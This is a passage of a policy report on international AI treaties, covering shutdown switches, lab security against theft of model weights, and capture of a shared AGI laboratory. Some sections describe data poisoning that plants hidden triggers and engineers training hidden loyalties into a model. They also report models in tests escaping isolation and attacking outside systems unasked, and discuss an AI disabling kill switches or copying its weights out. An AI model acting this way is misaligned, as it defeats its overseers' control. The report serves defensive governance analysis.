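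A state can sabotage a cheat without joining a race, which gives sabotage one advantage over a threat to resume racing. In one version of Gan's model, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let a cheat continue than race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Sabotage carries a risk of retaliation instead, which the MIRI draft tries to reduce with a promise that few governments would trust while under attack.

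### The off switch as a target

A remote shutdown system could stop a breakout without bombs. Scher and colleagues suggest two versions. In one, American and Chinese officials agree to install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. In the other, every new chip has a lock and needs regular approval from several parties to keep running.

A switch that needs a shutdown signal is useless if the host can block it, for example by cutting the site's outside connections. A chip that stops when its approval expires avoids this problem, but a broken cable or a cyberattack on the approval system could shut down lawful services across a country. Longer approval periods reduce that risk but give a cheat more time to keep computing. With a one-week approval, a million chips could perform 2.4×10^26 FLOP after the other parties stopped renewing it. To keep those chips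 below the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP, approvals would have to expire within 42 minutes.

Whoever holds the keys also gains influence over every country that depends on the chips. A government could threaten to withhold approval during a trade dispute, or a thief could steal the keys and demand payment. Dividing the keys among five holders and requiring three to agree to a shutdown would help, because an attacker would have to compromise three of them. But a cheating state could then prevent a shutdown by persuading three holders to do nothing.

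If the host secretly found a way around the lock, this could be worse than having no lock, because the other parties would keep relying on it until they tried to use it. Finke cautiously assumes that the parties will have no reliable way to halt one another's development, and that a violator would mainly risk its reputation.

### Ending the limits in an orderly way

States have less reason to break out if they can see a lawful end to the restrictions. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defenses, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their rules on ending obligations mainly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave.

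He compares possible conditions for raising an AI compute limit by four standards: whether they reflect the real danger, whether states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety. Progress in safety research is the most accurate measure of the danger, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. A period without AI accidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Safe use of restricted systems is also weak evidence that more powerful ones would be safe.

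Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept those conditions before raising the limit, which he expects to happen in gradual steps. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the arrangement for two more or end it.

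Finke also recommends letting parties leave on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so he reasons that if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to compete and began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. But four months' notice would protect members from each other less than MIRI's 12 months would. A member with a million chips in a finished data center could perform eight training runs the size of Grok 4's in four months. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

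The five-year deadline carries a similar risk. A state that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke notes that under fixed terms in general, companies that expect no renewal could also spend the final years preparing to expand. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. The parties could reduce the danger by capping the number of chips during the term and making gradual increases the default if negotiations failed.

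## Protecting a shared laboratory from theft and sabotage

A government whose own companies build advanced AI can influence who works on it, which networks the computers connect to and what happens after a break-in. If it stops that work and relies on a shared laboratory, an international staff makes those decisions, but the government still suffers if the staff makes bad ones.

West Germany once relied on the Netherlands to vet people with access to its nuclear technology, and some of that technology was stolen. In the early 1970s, the two countries and Britain founded the company Urenco to enrich uranium. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, took home centrifuge designs, some of them German, which Pakistan used in its nuclear weapons program.

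Theft would do more harm to a shared monopoly than to today's AI industry. Several companies now have models of similar strength, so a thief who copies one only catches up. Under a shared monopoly, the thief would have a model as good as the laboratory's, while the states that had kept the agreement would have none of their own. The thief could also keep improving the model without waiting for proof that it was safe. One theft could therefore end the monopoly and force the other members to restart programs they had closed years earlier.

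*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want a model's weights most of all. They already contain the results of the computing, data and research that went into training, so the thief only has to run the model. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, according to RAND. If a stolen model took up two terabytes, 25 H100 chips could hold it in memory, and a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could hold 40 copies. The same site would need about 40 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Theft would therefore make small hidden sites, which searchers are least likely to find, far more dangerous.

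### How secure the leading laboratories are

RAND's report defines five security levels by the strongest attack that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest attack in that class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million |
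| SL4 | routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels are based on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts sometimes disagreed significantly, so the levels are informed judgments about what would stop an attack.

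Leading companies are far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) put most leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3. The two estimates come from different people, so they are a poor measure of progress, but neither suggests that the companies could stop a determined state. By RAND's figures, SL5 should stop attacks with up to a thousand times the budget of the largest that SL3 should stop.

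*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor.

Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that consults security staff from several AI companies. It wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published a first draft of the rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many other controls to later versions. A shared laboratory that opened before 2028 would probably have to start with weaker protection.

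Under the draft, all sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in smaller enclaves within that network, where only tested and signed code may run, so researchers can't write and try out programs there as they normally would. The rooms have radio shielding, no wireless devices, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors, and nobody may be inside them alone.

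The draft also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which would help even if the other defenses failed. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to copy a two-terabyte model, compared with less than five hours at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for office networks.

A slow connection does much less to protect research ideas. Thiergart points out that an important algorithmic secret may be a few lines of code, which an engineer could memorize. Under a treaty that capped computing power, a stolen training method could be almost as valuable as stolen weights, because it would let a cheater get more out of a small number of hidden chips.

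### How attackers could get in

AI is probably making it easier to break into computer networks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* warns that AI can help attackers steal credentials, exploit vulnerabilities and work faster. The same abilities help defenders find and fix weaknesses, and OpenAI thinks defenders have an advantage for now, though it may not last.

If one automated break-in attempt cost $200, a criminal group with the $1 million budget that RAND assumed could pay for 5,000 attempts. Stealing from a well-guarded laboratory would take much more than that, but RAND set its budgets in 2024 with human attackers in mind, and the same money probably buys a stronger attack now.

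Cutting the laboratory off from the internet would block the most direct route for attackers, but members will want to use the models it builds. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, says nobody knows a reliable way to put a model online without risking its weights. Researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

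Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, lets a thief copy abilities without stealing the weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese companies did this by sending millions of requests to American models. A shared laboratory would find it hard to refuse such requests from its own members. MAGIC's plan to begin by sharing scientific results carries less risk of distillation than giving every member access to the model.

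Insiders can avoid many of the technical defenses. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and will probably continue to. The company also warned that foreign states could pressure employees after they join, which a background check before hiring would not reveal.

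The SL5 draft sets out five levels of vetting and monitoring and requires two people to approve any critical operation on the weights. Nevo thinks the harshest restrictions would affect only small groups, since most laboratory staff don't need to read the weights directly. That would make the rules easier to tolerate, but staff outside those groups would still know valuable research ideas.

Hardware can arrive already compromised. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) summarizes a warning by Harris and Harris that Chinese-made parts in American data centers could provide back doors, and that buyers often have no other supplier. A shared laboratory could test its parts and buy from several countries, as the SL5 draft advises, but it would then have more suppliers to check. Even genuine chips may be vulnerable, since Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of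 commercial AI chips don't promise protection against physical attack.

Equipment also leaks information through its power use, radio emissions, sound and vibration. Arnold describes an attack that reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. The attack recovered much less than a theft of a large model's weights would, but it shows why the SL5 draft requires shielding and filtered power lines. These defenses could conflict with treaty monitoring, because the power meters that verifiers would like to install in ordinary data centers collect the same kind of signal. Members would need another way to check what their own laboratory was doing, such as stationing observers inside.

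### Sabotage and the AI systems themselves

RAND's report covers only the theft of weights, but a saboteur may want to stop the laboratory's work or change its results. According to Arnold, Harris and Harris describe attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyze a data center. Members would soon notice such an attack.

Corrupted training data would be harder to notice. An attacker might plant material on the internet or in a purchased dataset that gives the finished model a hidden behavior, such as writing flawed code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Under the SL5 draft, the laboratory would hold all outside data in a separate area until automated tools, and in doubtful cases people, had checked it. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether better ones will be developed.

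A hidden flaw would be especially damaging in a shared monopoly, because every member would rely on the same model, with no independent one to compare it with. Sabotage could also help a state that was secretly training its own model. Thiergart warns that covert sabotage can gradually slow a project without anyone recognizing the cause. Delays would look even less suspicious at a laboratory that is supposed to work slowly.

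The AI systems may also attack the laboratory from inside. OpenAI says that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test the models' full abilities, but a laboratory that studies dangerous systems would have to run similar tests.

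The SL5 draft treats misaligned AI systems as a kind of insider threat but contains no measures designed specifically for them. Many defenses against spies should also help against a model, which would have to send its weights through the same slow connection to escape. Thiergart thinks strong containment can delay an escape, but that nothing would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. MAGIC's founders would have to decide in advance how capable a system they were willing to keep in the laboratory.

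### A staff from rival countries

A shared laboratory would deliberately hire scientists from rival states, who would have families, careers and legal duties in countries that might want a private copy of the model. Companies and national laboratories can look for ties to foreign governments when screening for spies, but at a shared laboratory that check would flag nearly everyone.

MAGIC cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept. The US military hid the nature of the project from 1942 to 1946, even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb. American officials had relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy.

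Members of a shared laboratory would have to either accept one another's security clearances or create a common one. Accepting one another's clearances would make the laboratory only as secure as the least careful member's vetting, while a common clearance would require members to share personal files with rivals. A thorough American background check can already take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. Letting every member veto candidates would reassure governments but might exclude many of the best researchers. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, so neither the United States nor China could easily do without the other's scientists.

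If two people must approve every operation on the weights, requiring them to come from rival countries could strengthen this safeguard. An American and a Chinese custodian are less likely to conspire than two who answer to the same government. But either country could then stop the laboratory's work by withdrawing its custodians.

The intelligence services that protect a shared laboratory would also be suspects in any theft or sabotage. Belfield expects that companies may need help from their state's intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should treat the security of leading laboratories as its own responsibility. A shared laboratory could ask several governments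 for help, but those best able to protect it would also be best able to steal from it, and an agency that designed the defenses would know their weak points.

Members could reduce this problem by making attackers defeat more than one country's equipment. The SL5 draft already requires links between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If one were American and the other Chinese, a back door in only one would not expose the data. This would work less well for the AI chips, because data has to be unencrypted while a chip is computing with it.

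Members could find it harder to respond to a break-in together than to guard against one together. Investigators might need to question a member's scientists while that member's representative sat on the governing board. A full report on how the thief got in would help honest members, but a guilty member would also learn from it which of its methods the investigators had discovered. The members could appoint a small investigating team beforehand and give it the power to lock down the model weights without a vote.

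The host country has an advantage over the other members because its builders, electricians and police are already there. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, and it later had to replace the top floors. Members of a shared laboratory would need their own inspectors at the building site from the beginning. The SL5 draft's strictest rules also require guards to answer an alarm within five minutes, so the guards would have to be based nearby and would probably be subject to the host's laws. A neutral host such as Singapore might have less reason to steal a model than the United States or China, but a powerful member could still put pressure on it. None of these precautions would stop a host that was willing to seize the site openly.

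### Three plans for securing a laboratory

Of the proposals for a shared laboratory, Hausenloy and colleagues' Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) has the most ambitious security plan. It would be one of the most secure facilities on Earth, with biometric locks, patrols and specialized encrypted hardware. Scientists who leaked secrets could go to prison, and those who left would be barred from working on similar projects. These penalties would depend on national courts, so a scientist who took secrets home at his own government's request would probably never face trial.

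Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including many countries conflicts with security, so they would restrict the most sensitive research to a select group. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would encourage a wider range of ideas but make security and control harder. The SL5 draft would require each enclave to stay in one building and any large transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, so the laboratories could hardly train one model together with today's methods. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging training updates once a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative.

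*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), named after the European physics laboratory, proposes a research institution that would reduce the risk of theft and sabotage by limiting membership to EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership would be tiered to protect sensitive technology. Some research would take place with universities and companies, while an in-house group would handle work that needed tighter security. Allies would find it easier to agree on security clearances than the United States and China would. But the institution would be one AI developer among many, and the states most able to attack it would remain outside with no stake in its success.

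A national project has the simplest chain of command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run one, without taking a position on whether it should. It recommends preparing detailed responses to the theft of model weights and to foreign military threats, and keeping auditors and a risk team separate from the people managing the risks. Urgent warnings could be modeled on CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

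A shared laboratory could copy the advance planning and the separate auditors. The warning system would be harder to copy, since an alert sent to every government at once might also reach the attacker. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that a centralized project with poor security could damage national security more than leaving development to private companies. This is also true of a shared project, and the damage would reach all of its members.

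### One laboratory or several

Supporters of a single project can argue that it leaves fewer sites to guard. Suppose that five laboratories each have a 10 percent chance a year of having their model weights stolen, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. Merging the five would reduce the chance of a theft as long as the combined laboratory's annual risk stayed below 41 percent.

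A shared laboratory's risk would probably rise above 10 percent, because attackers who had divided their efforts among five targets could concentrate on one. But one laboratory could hire the best security staff from all five and might reach SL5 years before five separate ones could. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger. A theft would also do more harm, since the thief would get the only model of its kind.

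The risk of theft also depends on how many people have access. If each of the five laboratories lets 50 people handle its weights, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one insider theft that year is 22 percent. A shared laboratory with 50 custodians in total would reduce the chance to about 5 percent. But if it had 20 members and each insisted on appointing ten custodians, 200 people would have access and the chance would be 18 percent. Most of the advantage of a single site would therefore disappear if every government demanded its own staff there.

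Sabotage is less likely to halt the work of several laboratories than of one. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of halting any one laboratory, independently of the others, the chance that all five laboratories in a group are halted is 1 in 100,000. The real advantage would be smaller, because the five would use similar chips and software, and one flaw could affect them all. But separate teams could at least compare their models and notice when one behaved strangely. A shared laboratory could keep some of this benefit by paying an independent group to repeat important experiments on less capable models, whose theft would matter less.

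MAGIC's slow schedule could also help. Its first models would be no more capable than existing ones, so an early thief would gain little, and members would have time to find out whether their vetting and joint guards worked. The danger would grow as the laboratory's models surpassed those available elsewhere. Members could require SL5 protection before the laboratory builds such models, but as the only body licensed to build them, it will be under pressure to start before that protection is in place.

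## Capture and misuse of the shared body

The shared laboratory is captured when its staff, chips and model weights begin to serve one member, a faction, the managers or a company that the laboratory depends on. A thief who copies the model leaves the original under the members' control, but capture takes that control away while the staff, chips and weights stay where they are. It can happen entirely through legal votes, appointments and contracts. The other members may not notice until they try to reverse a decision and find that they can't.

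### What a captor would gain

Someone who captured an inspectorate could accuse rivals on weak evidence, block findings against allies or loosen technical standards until they restricted nobody. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the inspectorate's director, adopts its budget and oversees its work, and any council member can veto the council's decisions. The United States and China could therefore each weaken the inspectorate without breaking any rules. If one did, the other would still have its own chips, researchers and intelligence services, so it could notice and respond.

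Whoever captured a shared monopoly would have exclusive use of the world's strongest AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any job a person can, might become a world government without anyone planning it.

1. If developers can make an AI system follow instructions reliably, the project has to decide whose. The obvious choice is its governing board, which would also settle anything the written rules left unclear.
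2. The AI might then improve itself so quickly that the project had superintelligence while everyone else had much weaker systems.
3. With that advantage, the project could disarm other countries or stop them from developing AI of their own.
4. Whoever controlled the board would decide whether anyone else got power back.

The second step is the most doubtful, and Forethought accepts that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be. MAGIC's slow schedule would give members more time to notice a problem. But since the moratorium would hold everyone else back, even a slow laboratory could build a large lead over several years.

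Adding members only partly protects a shared body against capture and misuse. A government can take over a company that becomes too powerful, and other countries can threaten that government. A consortium of governments has fewer potential opponents and might control the entire chip supply chain. Its members can restrain one another, but if they fail to, outsiders have less power to intervene.

### How voting weights can preserve control

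Through Intelsat, the United States shared a technology it dominated while keeping control of most decisions. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. New members could reduce that share, but never below 50.5 percent, so the United States could block any decision.

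Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. But for decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. Members made most decisions unanimously, though some may have seen no point in forcing a vote they would lose.

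The United States also had influence through COMSAT, the private American company that ran Intelsat's network. The president chose three of COMSAT's 15 directors, and the company had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. Many European governments thought it steered business toward American aerospace firms. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

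The United States had agreed to that renegotiation at the start, when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. The leading member of an AI project might instead see its lead grow. Forethought notes that this could make the United States less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control, and make a promise to renegotiate much harder to enforce.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as those on the AI's goals, deployment and the release of weights, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought suggests nine founders, so the United States would need at least five others to agree.

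The founders' rule is probably the more important check. Companies and other investors could buy up to 23 percent of the project's equity, but only countries could vote. If they bought the full 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent. That would give it a two-thirds majority on its own unless the treaty fixed its voting share separately. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include hiring or contracts. A member that controlled hiring and contracts for several years might not need to win a vote to shape the AI's goals.

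### What a veto costs

*Lit review of some international organisations* quotes the trade-off that a larger required majority makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states at risk of losing a vote. If nine founders each had a 90 percent chance of supporting a sensible proposal, independently of the others, it would have a 39 percent chance of passing if all nine had to agree and a 99 percent chance if six votes were enough.

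The damage from a deadlock depends on what it blocks. A deadlock over whether a laboratory may train a larger model pauses the training, which may be the safer outcome, but a deadlock over whether inspectors may visit a suspect site lets the suspected activity continue. Vetoes therefore make more sense for decisions to start dangerous work than for decisions to investigate or stop it. In a related proposal for a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and larger majorities for those that may be irreversible.

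The United States and the Soviet Union argued over vetoes in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. A report by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and enrichment plants. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that this would have made verification relatively simple, because any country with its own enrichment plant would clearly have been breaking the rules. The report's plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

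Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added automatic penalties that no great power could veto. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, passed on Baruch's list of punishable acts, which included seizing the proposed atomic authority's plants and interfering with its work. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic." They had reason to doubt it, since a vote alone would not force a great power to accept punishment.

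The two sides also disagreed about who should give up what first. The United States would have given up its nuclear advantage in stages as the system took effect, so it would have kept its bombs while other countries opened their mines and plants. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks.

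MAGIC would face a similar problem. American companies would have most of the computing power when the moratorium began, and China would have to stop its own projects before the shared laboratory had produced much. Members could require companies to hand over their best models on the first day, but rival governments' scientists would then have access to those models before the laboratory had proved it could keep them secure.

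The veto may not have prevented agreement in 1946. Soviet records in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe a deal was possible or desirable. The United Nations commission that considered the plan closed in 1952, and governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. This is plausible, but one failed negotiation at the start of the Cold War is limited evidence for it.

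States may be unwilling to confront a powerful violator even when no state has a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997. Britain did not do so even after it accused Russia of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. Governments probably worry about revealing their intelligence sources, provoking retaliation or finding nothing. An AI inspectorate could choose some sites at random so that no government had to make an accusation, but this would expose more secrets at innocent sites.

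### Taking control without winning a vote

A captor can also use the laboratory's dependence on its host, suppliers and staff. The table pairs each main route with a possible safeguard.

| Route to control | Safeguard | Price of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | several founders must also approve major decisions | slower decisions and possible deadlock |
| Veto | objections expire after a fixed time | the minority loses some protection |
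| Host country's laws | legal immunity for the laboratory and its staff | the host may be unable to investigate real crimes |
| A single supplier | suppliers in at least two countries | higher costs and more equipment to check |
| Staff appointments | joint selection and fixed terms | national bargaining and loss of experienced staff |
| Emergency powers | automatic expiry, with power only to stop work | no quick way to start an urgent defensive project |
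| Hidden control of the model | independent teams test it | more people with access to the weights |

A host government can influence the laboratory without seizing it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), which discusses the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its AI models, argues that even the most principled corporate document cannot constrain state power. A treaty would give a shared laboratory stronger legal protection, but that protection would still depend on the host's courts and police respecting it. American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems, even though the United States was its largest member.

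Intelsat also depended on American rockets and launched every satellite from Florida until 1983. France developed its own launchers partly to avoid this dependence. A shared AI laboratory would find it harder to replace its main supplier, because few companies can make advanced chips. If most of its chips came from companies in one country, that country could slow the laboratory's work by delaying deliveries.

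Managers may gain control because they understand the work better than the board does. Forethought's project would hire one or more AI companies to develop its models. The companies' engineers would choose which results to report and could present the board with options that all suited their employer. Hiring two companies would let each check the other's work, though it would duplicate effort and give more people access to sensitive research. Emergency powers can also strengthen managers. The council members' veto in the MIRI draft protects against a rogue director but could delay an urgent safety measure.

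Hidden control of the model would be the hardest form of capture to detect. A few engineers might train the model to favor them in certain situations while behaving normally in tests. The board could then keep every formal power without controlling the AI. Independent teams could look for such behavior, but no current test can rule out a hidden loyalty.

Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding members, if technically feasible, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. All founders would also have access to kill switches in the data centers, half of which would be in the United States. These measures would make an open seizure harder. But the weights must be unlocked while the model is running, and a kill switch helps only until someone copies the weights to other chips. Neither measure would stop someone who controlled the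 model through its training.

### One shared project or several

The case for a shared monopoly is that it could end the race to build stronger AI. Without close competitors, a laboratory could stop for safety work, and Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Several governments would also oversee decisions that a company or a single government would otherwise make alone. Hausenloy and colleagues add that countries with no chance of winning the race would gain some influence over AI development.

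The case against a shared monopoly on advanced AI is that it removes the check rival governments place on one another. When several governments have their own systems and one abuses its AI, the others can respond with theirs. A shared monopoly relies on its members to restrain it from inside. They may have years to correct a bad board if AI advances slowly, but if it advances very quickly, the first successful capture could be permanent.

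Members would also have to choose between ending the race and sharing control only with governments they trust. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because of a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. The survey didn't measure how governments would vote on a board. A coalition that gave China no real say could also drive it to continue its own program, which would prolong the race.

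Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable and proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. By his own judgment, this partnership ranks above private and national projects on five of seven desirable qualities, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. He expects the US government to make the final decisions, because consensus or voting could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted.

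Allies in an AI partnership with the United States could object or withdraw, taking their money, scientists and chip-making equipment with them. This threat would be strongest before the project succeeded. During the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada gave the United States research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Allies in an AI project could similarly lose their influence once the United States had a finished model.

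Middle powers could build their own project instead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they pool talent, data and computing power under state oversight, while leaving managers enough freedom to avoid paralysis. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Planned European facilities would provide at least 500,000 AI chips by 2027. But middle powers would start far behind the United States, which had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, compared with about 5 percent for the European Union.

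Someone who captured this partnership would gain powerful AI but would still face American and Chinese competitors. Abecassis and colleagues also expect members with different interests to find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from others. But the partnership would initially depend on American-made chips, and it would add another developer to the AI race.

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence tries to combine a central body with outside checks. The body would supervise most advanced AI development in a few secure facilities, and leaders appointed for fixed terms would make quick decisions. As a check on the body, a large minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off computing facilities, and a large enough minority could also vote to pause AI progress. As a last resort, states with suitable weapons could destroy the facilities, which would be in remote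 places.

If 20 members had equal votes, any six would have the 30 percent needed to use the shared switch. A captor would need to win over at least 15 members to prevent a shutdown, but any six could also threaten to cut off the other 14 during an unrelated dispute. If votes were weighted under Forethought's allocation, the United States could reach 30 percent alone, but the other eight founders would have only about 15 percent between them.

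The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on states keeping the ability to overpower a body that supervises the strongest AI. The proposal would let the body use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe systems and defenses, but a captor could ignore that rule. The switches would have to work even if the AI tried to disable them, and a state might hesitate to bomb a facility on a nuclear power's territory. The plan offers more ways to stop a captured body than MAGIC does, but the last of them, bombing, could start a war.

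| Arrangement | Who would make decisions? | Main protection against capture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | its members, under rules they have yet to write | joint supervision | no rival laboratory to act as a check |
| US-led allied partnership | mainly the United States | allies can withdraw | withdrawal matters less once the model exists |
| Middle-power partnership | appointed managers, overseen by members | competing projects elsewhere | does not end the race |
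| Multi-sovereign deterrence | a central body | states can shut it down or attack it | blackmail, or a body that becomes too strong |

### When national regulators are captured

An international body may depend on national regulators, who know the companies and can punish them. *A Narrow Path*, the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, calls for national regulators with enough political independence to stop training runs, revoke licenses and dissolve companies. According to a red-team analysis of ways the plan could fail in China, regulators there would probably lack that independence. In its scenario, they overlook one underreported training run or weak safety test at a time until a laboratory has gone far beyond the agreed limits.

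Pressure could come from local as well as national officials. Chinese local leaders benefit when companies bring investment and prestige to their regions, so they may protect an AI company that the central government wants to restrict. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved only after the central government sent its own inspection teams.

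Central inspectors would help if local officials were hiding violations from Beijing, but not if Beijing itself wanted to break the treaty. In that case, stronger central control could make a secret project easier to organize. The analysis therefore recommends relying less on political independence and more on technical competence, transparency and international supervision. Its example is China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators inside Party-led ministries work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

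Similar pressures take different forms in the United States. American states compete for data centers with tax breaks, and companies can lobby Congress or sue to delay rules they dislike. Belfield notes that the technology sector makes up about a third of the S&P 500's value, so a president would hesitate to enforce a treaty in a way that might crash the stock market. Regulators also depend on industry expertise. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification.

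American courts, journalists and opposition politicians are freer to expose a captured regulator than their Chinese counterparts, but they would be much less able to do so if the US government classified AI development as a military secret. Treaty inspectors should therefore apply the same checks in both countries, without assuming that either country's regulator is independent.

Inspectors could begin by rechecking a random sample of each regulator's reports. If 5 percent were false, 60 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A regulator that falsified only its report on one favored laboratory would probably escape detection, so inspectors would also need to check the largest developers directly every time.

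## How states decide whether the risks are acceptable

No inspection system will catch every hidden chip or mislabeled computing job, so each government has to decide how much risk of cheating it can accept. That decision depends on how good the monitoring is, what it thinks a cheat would gain, and what it thinks would happen without an agreement.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what a state gains if it cheats undetected, P what it loses if the other parties catch it in time, and d the probability that they do. On average, cheating pays when

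(1 − d) × G > d × P

To deter cheating, d must be greater than G / (G + P). If G is 9 and P is 1, monitors must catch more than 90 percent of attempts. If they catch only 80 percent, a cheater still gains 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 on average. Gan's example uses the same calculation with a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5, so 32 percent was enough. The required percentage depends entirely on G and P, which nobody can measure.

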